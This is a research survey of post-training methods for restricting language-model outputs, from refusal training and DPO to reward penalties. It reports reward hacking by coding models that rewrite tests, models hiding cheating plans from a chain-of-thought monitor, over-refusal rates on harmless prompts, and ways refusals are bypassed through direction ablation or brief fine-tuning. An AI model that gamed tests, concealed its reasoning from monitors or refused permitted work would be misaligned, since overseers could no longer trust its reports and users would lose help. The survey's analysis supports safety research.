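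A model may also pick up another model's attitudes from text that does not mention them. In *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, researchers prompt a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then have it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that researchers have found the effect in models from OpenAI and in Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma families.

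A filter for mentions of cats would remove nothing from a list of numbers. This would be a serious problem for developers who train new models on the outputs of old ones, as OpenAI did before it discovered the goblins. However, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. If that is right, the problem is mainly limited to this kind of fine-tuning. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily check the explanation on the company's models.

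### Can a filtered model learn to refuse?

A developer who filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data usually still wants the model to refuse dangerous requests, because a confident wrong answer about a toxin could also hurt someone. Researchers disagree about whether filtering makes these refusals harder to teach.

The evidence that filtering can make a model harder to make safe comes mostly from work on toxic text. Li et al. and Maini et al. both found that models trained on filtered data and then trained to behave safely were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on the unfiltered text. On this view, a model needs exposure to harmful material to recognise it. One result from Tice et al. is consistent with this. After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did.

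Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medicine, at least when they removed tokens. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions nearly as often as health questions.

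The results probably differ because the tasks do. Rathi and Radford suggest that their model learned to refuse whenever the input contained words it had hardly ever trained on, which is an easy signal to detect. Toxic text gives no such signal because it combines familiar words in unpleasant ways, and a model must train on some of those combinations to tell a slur from a quotation. Their explanation does not obviously account for the poor result with filtered documents, where medical words were also rare. Perhaps enough medical words remained in the other documents to make the signal less clear.

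The shortcut also limits how precisely a model can refuse. Rathi and Radford tested whether simple classifiers could tell medical from non-medical text using a model's internal states. The classifiers worked almost as well on the filtered models as on the unfiltered one, but had more trouble separating neurology from infectious disease on the filtered models. A developer who wants a model to discuss vaccination but refuse to explain how to make a virus spread faster needs it to make that kind of distinction within a subject, and a model that has read nothing about viruses is likely to have difficulty learning to do so.

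## Training on example answers and preferences

A model trained on text about nerve agents can still learn to decline questions about them. Developers teach this in post-training, either with example answers for the model to imitate or with pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Both methods lower the probability of restricted output, $P_\theta(C \mid x)$, by adjusting a pretrained model, which takes far less compute than pretraining a new one on filtered text.

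### Imitating refusals

For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}).$$

Training on example answers minimizes the same prediction error as pretraining, but counts it only over the tokens of the answer. To teach refusals, a developer includes harmful requests followed by refusals. A dataset containing only refusals would teach the model to refuse everything, so developers mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers. For example, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*.

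A model can write the example refusals. OpenAI generated the examples for its reasoning models o1 and o3 with a method it calls deliberative alignment, summarised in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025). A model receives the prompt together with the company's written safety policy, reasons about the policy, and answers. A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then uses the remaining examples for SFT with the policy deleted from the prompt, so the new model learns to recall the relevant rules in its chain of thought.

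SFT raises the probability of the refusal, which lowers the probability of a bad answer only indirectly, because probabilities sum to one. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) analyzes this effect in a simplified model that chooses between one good answer and one bad one. In that model, SFT's downward pressure on the bad answer shrinks roughly with the square of the answer's probability. When that probability falls from 10% to 1%, the pressure falls about 90-fold, compared with only about tenfold for methods that train directly against the bad answer.

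### Reward models

Comparing two answers is often easier than writing a perfect one. In the usual procedure, the developer collects choices between pairs of the model's answers and trains a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$, to predict them. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

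$$\Pr(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If one answer scores two points higher than another, the model predicts that raters will prefer it 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that score well. The developer also subtracts a charge for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling the ones it trained on. The quantity to maximise is

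$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this difference.

### Direct preference optimisation

This procedure involves several models and a lot of sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. For any given reward, the model that maximises the expression above has a known form, and that form can be solved for the reward:

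$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is practically impossible to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log \sigma(m)\bigr], \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right].$$

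The first logarithm is the change in the log-probability of the preferred answer since training began, and the second is the same change for the rejected answer. The *margin* $m$ is their difference multiplied by $\beta$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a stored dataset of pairs. The loss is low when the margin is large, so training moves the model towards preferred answers and away from rejected ones. For a restricted category, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer to the same request.

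Each pair pushes on the weights with a strength proportional to

$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 1/2, because the model and its reference copy are identical at the start. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the difference between the two log-ratios reaches 50, the margin is 5. The weight is then $\sigma(-5) \approx 0.007$, about 75 times smaller than at the start, so the pair has almost no further effect on the model.

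This happens whether or not the model's typical outputs have changed, because the margin depends only on two stored answers. For example, the log-probability of the preferred answer might rise by 10 and that of the rejected answer fall by 40. If the rejected answer is 200 tokens long, a fall of 40 is only 0.2 per token, which makes each token about 18% less likely on average. The full text of the rejected answer becomes far less likely, but it was never likely to appear word for word, and a new answer with the same fault may still be quite likely.

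Training for longer helps little. In the simplified setting of Xu and colleagues, the margin grows with the logarithm of training time. By their equation, a margin of 10 takes about 145 times as much training as a margin of 5. They tested models from five families and found that the margin grew in the predicted shape, after they fitted one number to account for the many pairs that share the same weights. Later in training, the pairs the model has not yet learned have the most influence.

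If 5% of the pairs are labelled the wrong way round, the log-ratio difference should in theory settle near 29 at $\beta = 0.1$ instead of growing indefinitely. A related method, IPO, replaces the DPO loss with a squared error around a fixed target, so the difference levels off even when every label is correct.

A more serious problem is that the margin measures only the difference between the two answers. If the preferred answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 60, the difference is again 50, and the loss is as low as before. The lost probability must go to other answers. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives a small example in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". Similarly, preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability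 moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs that contributed most to this shift largely prevented it.

### The first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argued that refusal training mostly changes how a model's answer begins. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to a set of 330 harmful requests. Meta's base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When the researchers started the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure dropped to 2.1%. The model had already learned how a refusal continues during pretraining, so refusal training only had to make the opening more likely.

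To check whether trained models really take this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared them with their base versions token by token. They went through harmful answers and computed the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at each position $k$:

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<k}) \,\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<k})\bigr).$$

The trained model's predictions differed much more from those of a model that had never learned to refuse in the first few tokens of a harmful answer than further in, where they were close. In bypass tests, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

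The training data explains much of this. People who write example refusals refuse at once, so the data contains few answers that start to help with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning has the same gap because it scores the model's own answers. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings that would earn a low score. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical reason. If the preceding text largely determines each next token, training can adjust very little at later positions, and the learning signal concentrates on the opening.

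Qi and colleagues made the change deeper by adding examples that begin as harmful answers and then turn into refusals. More recent work does this through reasoning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that the divergence stays high throughout the answer on safety prompts and low on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before it answers, and the divergence spreads across that assessment, peaks near the decision, and then fades.

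So shallowness comes from particular training data and objectives, and newer methods can avoid it. *ShallowDefend* describes current models in general as shallow, but it bases that claim on the 2024 result. A high divergence means that two models predict different text, which doesn't establish that the trained one is harder to get around.

### One direction or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. It found that refusal in each model depended on activity along one direction in the space of its internal states as it read a request. Without that activity, the models mostly stopped refusing. In one standard test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 7% to 79% for Qwen 7B, and from 0% to 23% for Llama-2 7B.

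Adding activity along the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Google's Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide the information because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The researchers had induced this refusal, and the model produced a justification to fit it, so the reason a model gives for refusing may not be what caused the refusal.

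*Minionese* (2026) reviews two later studies, both from 2025, that complicate the idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that could each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so a model can still represent a request as harmful when it fails to refuse.

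Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including declining to assist with crime, asking for missing information, and saying that a task is beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the direction for safety refusals was suppressed, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that they decline for other reasons, such as missing information.

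However, strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues broke the internal states into smaller features and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, plus specialised features for particular topics and styles. The 2024 result is therefore a fairly good description of how to control refusal, but a less accurate one of how a model represents it.

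The shared core may explain why caution spreads to nearby subjects. If training on weapons questions strengthens features that the model also uses to refuse medical or legal questions, it will become more reluctant to answer those too. This is a conjecture about training, because Joad and colleagues directly changed the internal states of models that were already trained.

The training method also affects how a model represents refusal internally. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of three base models, with 8 to 9 billion parameters, in three ways: ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that include reasoning about safety, and ORPO, a method related to DPO that also learns from preference pairs. In all three models, the refusal directions after ordinary SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction after training on reasoning. In the Llama and Qwen models, the refusal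 signal peaked partway through the network after ordinary SFT and ORPO, whereas it built up gradually after training on reasoning.

### A thin wrapper

Neither result shows what happens to the knowledge behind a refused answer. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using artificial settings where they knew exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning. In one, they took a small model that could count how often a certain letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. The two counts always differed by the same amount in the fine-tuning data, so the model could get every answer right by still counting the old letter and adding a constant.

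Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually left the old ability in place and added a small transformation on top of it, which they call a *wrapper*. The wrapper was often confined to a few weights. Removing those weights restored the old ability, as did a few steps of training on a task that used it. Experiments on a model trained on simple children's stories gave similar results.

A restriction that works this way amounts to suppression. Studies of full-sized models mostly support this. Qi and colleagues found that six steps of further training raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues cited many studies in which several hundred steps or fewer of further training undid safeguards added after pretraining, including safeguards designed to resist it. Determining whether some forms of training change a model more deeply than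 a wrapper does requires a direct comparison of methods, which appears in a later section.

### False refusals and lost ability

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how their training affected behaviour. They counted false refusals on 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test made of questions that look dangerous, like how to kill a frozen computer program. They then ran 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts and counted how many got a harmful answer, which the table below lists as bypassed refusals.

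| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: false refusals | Llama-3.1-8B: bypassed | Gemma-2-9B: false refusals | Gemma-2-9B: bypassed | Qwen3-8B: false refusals | Qwen3-8B: bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 6.0% | 55.5% | 0.4% | 59.1% | 17.2% | 51.2% |
| Ordinary SFT | 59.6% | 47.8% | 36.0% | 44.2% | 62.4% | 35.3% |
| SFT with reasoning | 42.8% | 45.3% | 0.8% | 38.6% | 24.0% | 36.6% |
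| ORPO | 34.4% | 21.8% | 31.6% | 3.4% | 32.0% | 18.8% |

In Llama, ordinary SFT increased false refusals tenfold but reduced bypassed refusals by less than eight percentage points. A model that had learned to react to alarming words would behave this way, refusing harmless questions that contain them and still answering harmful ones phrased differently. Adding reasoning to the examples reduced false refusals in all three models and almost eliminated them in Gemma.

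ORPO appears to resist bypasses best, but part of its advantage may come from training on more safety examples. It requires a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 11,179 prompts built around the safety dataset, compared with 20,000 mostly ordinary prompts for both kinds of SFT. They detected false refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses polite answers that avoid the question.

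These percentages are much higher than an ordinary user would see, because XSTest concentrates on difficult wording and a small model with one round of training on 20,000 examples is very different from a commercial assistant. The differences between rows are more informative than any single number.

General ability is harder to judge. On 200 exam questions, Llama answered 35.5% correctly after ordinary SFT, 31.5% after SFT with reasoning, and 28.5% after ORPO, but with so few questions these differences could be due to chance. Gemma scored 53 to 55% after ordinary SFT and 40 to 44% after training with reasoning. The version of Gemma trained with reasoning almost never refused a harmless prompt, but it seems to have lost some general knowledge as a result.

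### Judging the answer instead of the request

A refusal can be correct but unhelpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a shift in post-training from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. The best-documented example is the *safe-completion* training that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025.

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI motivate their approach with a question about igniting a firework compound from a distance. o3 answered in full when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when a slightly different wording made it sound more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. Refusal training had taught o3 to judge the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise or misread.

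Refusal training sorts prompts $x$ into acceptable and unacceptable ones, while safe-completion training is meant to lower the probability only of answers $y$ in the category $C$. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The policy used to restrict answers when the user was seeking instructions, and it now restricts them when they would materially lower the barrier to causing harm. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to hurt someone.

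Training begins with SFT on examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a safe completion that stays general and leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows. One reward model scores how well the answer complies with the policy, $s$, and another scores how helpful it is, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

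$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a full answer to a borderline question has $h = 1$ but $s = 0.2$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a general overview has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. The rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favours the overview. A seriously harmful answer has $s = 0$ and earns no reward, however helpful it is. Offering useful alternatives also raises the helpfulness score, so a model can earn a good reward even when it has to decline the request itself.

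OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, and by comparing two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The second comparison is less controlled, because the released models differ in much besides safety training. Automatic graders scored answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, and most of the prompts were about wrongdoing.

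In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left safety about the same for plainly benign or malicious requests. However, it led to slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones.

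Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and an answer with concrete alternatives up to three points. Human judgments are therefore a useful check. Reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. They also rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful in 56% of cases and less helpful in 32%.

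The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two models scored equally on safety for these prompts, and the one trained with safe completions scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

The approach depends on the model and its graders recognising which details, such as a temperature, quantity or missing step, would turn a safe partial answer about general chemistry into instructions, whereas a refusal requires only a rough idea of the topic. OpenAI's graders also scored each answer separately, so these experiments don't show how much someone could learn by asking a dozen narrow questions and combining the acceptable overviews.

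## Penalties in reinforcement learning

A developer can also put a restriction straight into the reward. Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward for doing the task well, and let $d(x,y)$ be a detector that returns 1 if the output is in the category and 0 if it is not. A *reward penalty* of size $\lambda$ changes the reward to

$$r(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\, d(x,y).$$

The detector can be a word search, a trained classifier, or a language model given written rules. Some detectors return a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the penalty grows with that score.

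This differs from learning from comparisons. A comparison only ranks two answers, and in DPO both of them come from a stored dataset. A penalty sets a fixed price on the category and applies it to answers the model has only just written. If the model finds a new wording for an old fault, the penalty still applies, provided the detector recognises the new wording. The model does have to produce the fault during training, because reinforcement learning gets no signal from a group of attempts that all earn the same score. (OpenAI's goblin reward was the same mechanism with the sign reversed.)

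### What a penalty does to the probabilities

As with an ordinary reward model, the developer usually charges the model for moving away from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity to maximise is then

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y) - \lambda\, d(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\bigr),$$

and the best possible model has the probabilities

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, d(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

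where $Z(x)$ rescales them so that they sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a short proof. For a single prompt, the objective can be rearranged into

$$J(\theta) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*\bigr).$$

The first term does not depend on the weights. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities, so the maximum is at $p^*$. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) connects this result to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s, and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

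If two outputs have the same task reward and only one is penalised, the penalty multiplies that output's probability relative to the other's by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$. The effect therefore depends only on the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$. A large penalty $\lambda$ does little if $\beta$, the weight on staying close to the reference model, is also large.

Suppose that the restricted category makes up 20% of the reference model's outputs, that all outputs have equal task reward, and that $\lambda/\beta = 3$. Then $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, and a perfect detector leaves

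$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.05}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.05} \approx 1.2\%.$$

Now suppose that the detector misses a tenth of the category. The part it catches shrinks from 18% to about 0.9% before rescaling, while the part it misses stays at 2%. The category now makes up

$$\frac{0.18 \times 0.05 + 0.02}{0.8 + 0.18 \times 0.05 + 0.02} \approx 3.5\%$$

of outputs. The missed kind was 10% of the category before training and is about 69% of it afterwards. It has also become slightly more common in absolute terms, from 2% of all outputs to 2.4%, because it takes a share of the probability that the caught outputs lost.

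A larger penalty does not solve this.

| $\lambda/\beta$ | Category, perfect detector | Category, detector that misses a tenth | Missed kind as a share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 3.5% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 2.5% | 98% |
| No limit | 0% | 2.4% | 100% |

A penalty selects for restricted outputs that its detector misses, so a developer who measures the result with the same detector will see a rate close to zero in the bottom rows of the table, even though the true rate has stopped falling.

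The formula describes the end point of ideal training, in which the probability of each output can change independently. Real runs stop earlier, and a real network uses the same weights for all its outputs. Penalising "goblin" might therefore also make "gremlin" rarer, even if the detector does not flag it. Only experiments can show how much this helps, and the most informative ones come from coding.

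### Penalties on cheating

*Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure. For example, a coding model can pass a test by rewriting the test instead of fixing its program. Cheating is harder to penalise than the category in the example, because a successful cheat earns more task reward than an honest failure.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on programming problems. Code that passed the visible tests earned a reward of 1, and other code earned 0. A detector computed a cheating score between 0 and 1 from the internal states that the model already produces as it writes code. After 120 training steps, one set of runs with $\beta = 0.1$ gave these results on problems held out from training.

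| Penalty $\lambda$ | Cheating, as a share of passing solutions | Honest passes, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The weakest penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$, had almost no effect because cheating still earned more than failing honestly. A cheat that the detector catches with full confidence earns 0.5, while an honest failure earns 0. On a problem the model can't solve honestly, ideal training would multiply the odds of cheating over failing by $e^{0.5/0.1} \approx 148$. If the penalty is larger than the reward for passing, the same cheat scores below an honest failure. Honest passes more than tripled under the strong penalty, so the model did not just learn to give up. The environment was built for studying cheating, so the cheating rate without a penalty is weak evidence about ordinary coding.

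At $\lambda = 10$ the formula predicts almost no detected cheating, but 2.7% remained because 120 steps fall well short of ideal training. At $\lambda = 1$, longer training greatly reduced cheating, and Jiang and colleagues found none among the passing solutions between steps 260 and 360.

Another, cruder detector scored the finished files by the words they contained. Given a random cheating solution and a random honest one, it initially scored the cheating one higher 96% of the time. By step 240 of training against it, with $\lambda = 10$, this had fallen to 14%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Cheating had returned, making up 46% of the passing solutions in training, and the detector scored 339 of the 344 cheating solutions below its halfway mark. Most of these no longer contained comments. The detector based on internal states, which was not used during this run, still flagged 96%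 of them.

The measured results follow the same pattern as the worked example but are more extreme, since the kind of cheating the detector missed made up almost 99% of the cheating that remained. A third detector, which needed almost as little compute, examined the structure of the code and its use of values from the tests, and it kept cheating at 1.2% through 240 steps. A program can be reworded without changing what it does, but it is hard to tamper with a test without leaving a trace in the test file. A penalty probably stays effective longer when its detector relies on evidence that the behaviour cannot easily avoid leaving.

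The detector's training examples also matter. Jiang and colleagues compared detectors trained to recognise any attempt to cheat with detectors trained to recognise only successful cheats. When the model was free to edit the tests, the detectors trained on successes ranked attempts above honest work in only 13% to 65% of comparisons, because their training data had labelled every failed cheat as innocent. The detectors trained on attempts did so in over 94%. Failed attempts need a penalty too, because otherwise the model can keep practising until one succeeds.

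### Where penalties have worked

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports good results with much smaller penalties. The models had to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They could edit both the problem file and the test file, so they could cheat by changing the target or making the test approve everything. OpenAI's o4-mini had written about 15,600 example solutions for supervised fine-tuning and had cheated in 1.2% of them. After training on these examples and then reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its answers.

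The researchers then gave each detected cheat a reward of $1-p$, with $p$ set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, with larger penalties reducing it more, and the model kept getting better at solving the problems properly. Instructions in the prompt not to touch the tests reduced cheating faster but also severely reduced the share of correct solutions, which fell to zero under the stricter wording. The penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems that the model had not trained on, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

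Even at $p = 0.75$, a cheat earned more than an honest failure, as it did in *HACKTRACE* when the weakest penalty failed. The results probably differed because the number puzzles were easier, and a model that can solve a puzzle honestly earns 1 for doing so instead of $1-p$ for cheating. Khalifa and colleagues also had a nearly perfect detector, since cheating in this game requires changing a file and a program can check for changes. They note that their setting covers only open cheating within a single turn. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better than any penalty. Cheating then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

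Penalties have also worked against verbal habits, at least when the detector keeps changing. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model to write stories and another to reply to patients as a counsellor, each with a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward scores rose steadily while the writing got worse. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

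Their remedy combines comparisons and penalties:

$$r(x,y) = s(x,y) - \lambda\, n_t(x,y).$$

Here $s$ is the score from the reward model, and $n_t$ is the number of habits on the current penalty list that appear in the output at step $t$. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their scores, looks for a habit that seems to raise the score, and writes a description of it. A smaller model then checks every new output against the whole list, and each habit it finds lowers the reward by 0.5. Habits that it no longer finds are removed from the list.

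Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. At the end of training, counselling replies showed fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without penalties. This comparison somewhat favours the method, because the method itself found the listed habits. The penalties also improved the writing as measured by independent benchmarks, which are a better check. Late in training, the counselling model scored 3.84 with penalties and 3.39 without them, and the storytelling model scored 60.8 with penalties and 56.0 without them.

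Rewriting the list as the model changes addresses the selection problem directly but incompletely. The large model proposes a penalty only when it detects the same habit in answers to at least two different prompts, so habits that are rare or that it doesn't identify as faults can still spread.

### Penalising the chain of thought

A model's plan to cheat often appears in its chain of thought before it acts. This makes the chain of thought very useful for detecting cheating, and penalizing such plans when they appear there seems natural.

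In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model, of the o3-mini generation, as it trained on coding tasks. The reasoning model had learned to make tests pass without writing working code. GPT-4o caught 60% of the systematic cheats when it saw only the model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought.

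The researchers then added the monitor's verdict on the model's reasoning to the reward. The model at first cheated less and solved more tasks. After more of this training, it still cheated at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer mentioned the intention to cheat, and the monitor stopped detecting it. In their summary of the experiment, Khalifa and colleagues describe the rate of cheating under this obfuscation as high.

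In the worked example's terms, the category was "cheating", and the detector missed "cheating after innocent-looking reasoning", which training made more common. This is worse than an ordinary leak because the developer also loses the monitor that would have revealed the cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend accepting what they call a monitorability tax. The developer avoids putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought and tolerates somewhat worse behavior in order to keep the model's plans readable.

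A reward on reasoning text may not always have this effect. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* proposes that the danger arises when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the result, so that the reasoning needed for a good result scores badly. In one of its experiments, a model must track a series of coin flips, and a length penalty leads it to use abbreviations that a reader can no longer interpret with confidence, although nobody intended to hide anything. The conflict was sharper in Baker and colleagues' experiment, because the model earned task reward by planning a cheat but lost it by writing the plan down.

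### When the penalty covers only the answer

The obvious way to follow the advice, penalising the final answer and showing the detector nothing else, can still change the reasoning text, according to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori et al., 2025), presented at ICLR in 2026. The paper describes two mechanisms.

One is generalisation. The same weights write the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to avoid something in its answers may also start avoiding it in its reasoning. The other comes from the way reinforcement learning assigns credit. Let $c$ be the chain of thought and $o$ the answer. Leaving the KL term aside, training moves the weights in the direction

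$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[r(x,o)\,\bigl(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o \mid x, c)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The reward depends only on the answer, but it multiplies the gradient terms for both the reasoning and the answer. Reasoning that tends to come before a high-scoring answer therefore becomes more likely, even though no detector was applied to the reasoning.

The formula for the ideal model shows the size of this effect. Suppose a model reasons in two styles, equally often and with equal task reward. Half of the answers that follow the frank style fall into the penalised category, compared with a tenth of those that follow the reticent style. With a perfect detector on the answers and $\lambda/\beta = 3$, the frank style keeps $0.5 + 0.5e^{-3} \approx 0.52$ of its weight and the reticent style keeps $0.9 + 0.1e^{-3} \approx 0.90$. After rescaling, the model uses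 the reticent style about 63% of the time, up from 50%.

Penalising a model's answers can also change its reasoning. This can be harmless or even desirable, because a model that plans fewer bad answers ought to write fewer of them. It does harm when training penalises the model for admitting something rather than for doing it. If a model loses reward for mentioning a shortcut in its answer, and reasoning about the shortcut makes the mention more likely, then training favours reasoning that leaves the shortcut out, though the model may still take it.

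Drori and colleagues propose a separate mitigation for each mechanism. They limit generalisation by using separate weights for the reasoning and the answer, which they call "Mind & Face", so that training on the answer does not change the weights that produce the reasoning. They address credit assignment with *reward targeting*, in which the answer tokens receive the full reward, including the penalty, while the reasoning tokens receive only the task reward. This replaces $r$ with $R$ in the first term of the expression above. Models trained with these changes achieved a better combination of readable reasoning and task performance than models trained in the ordinary way.

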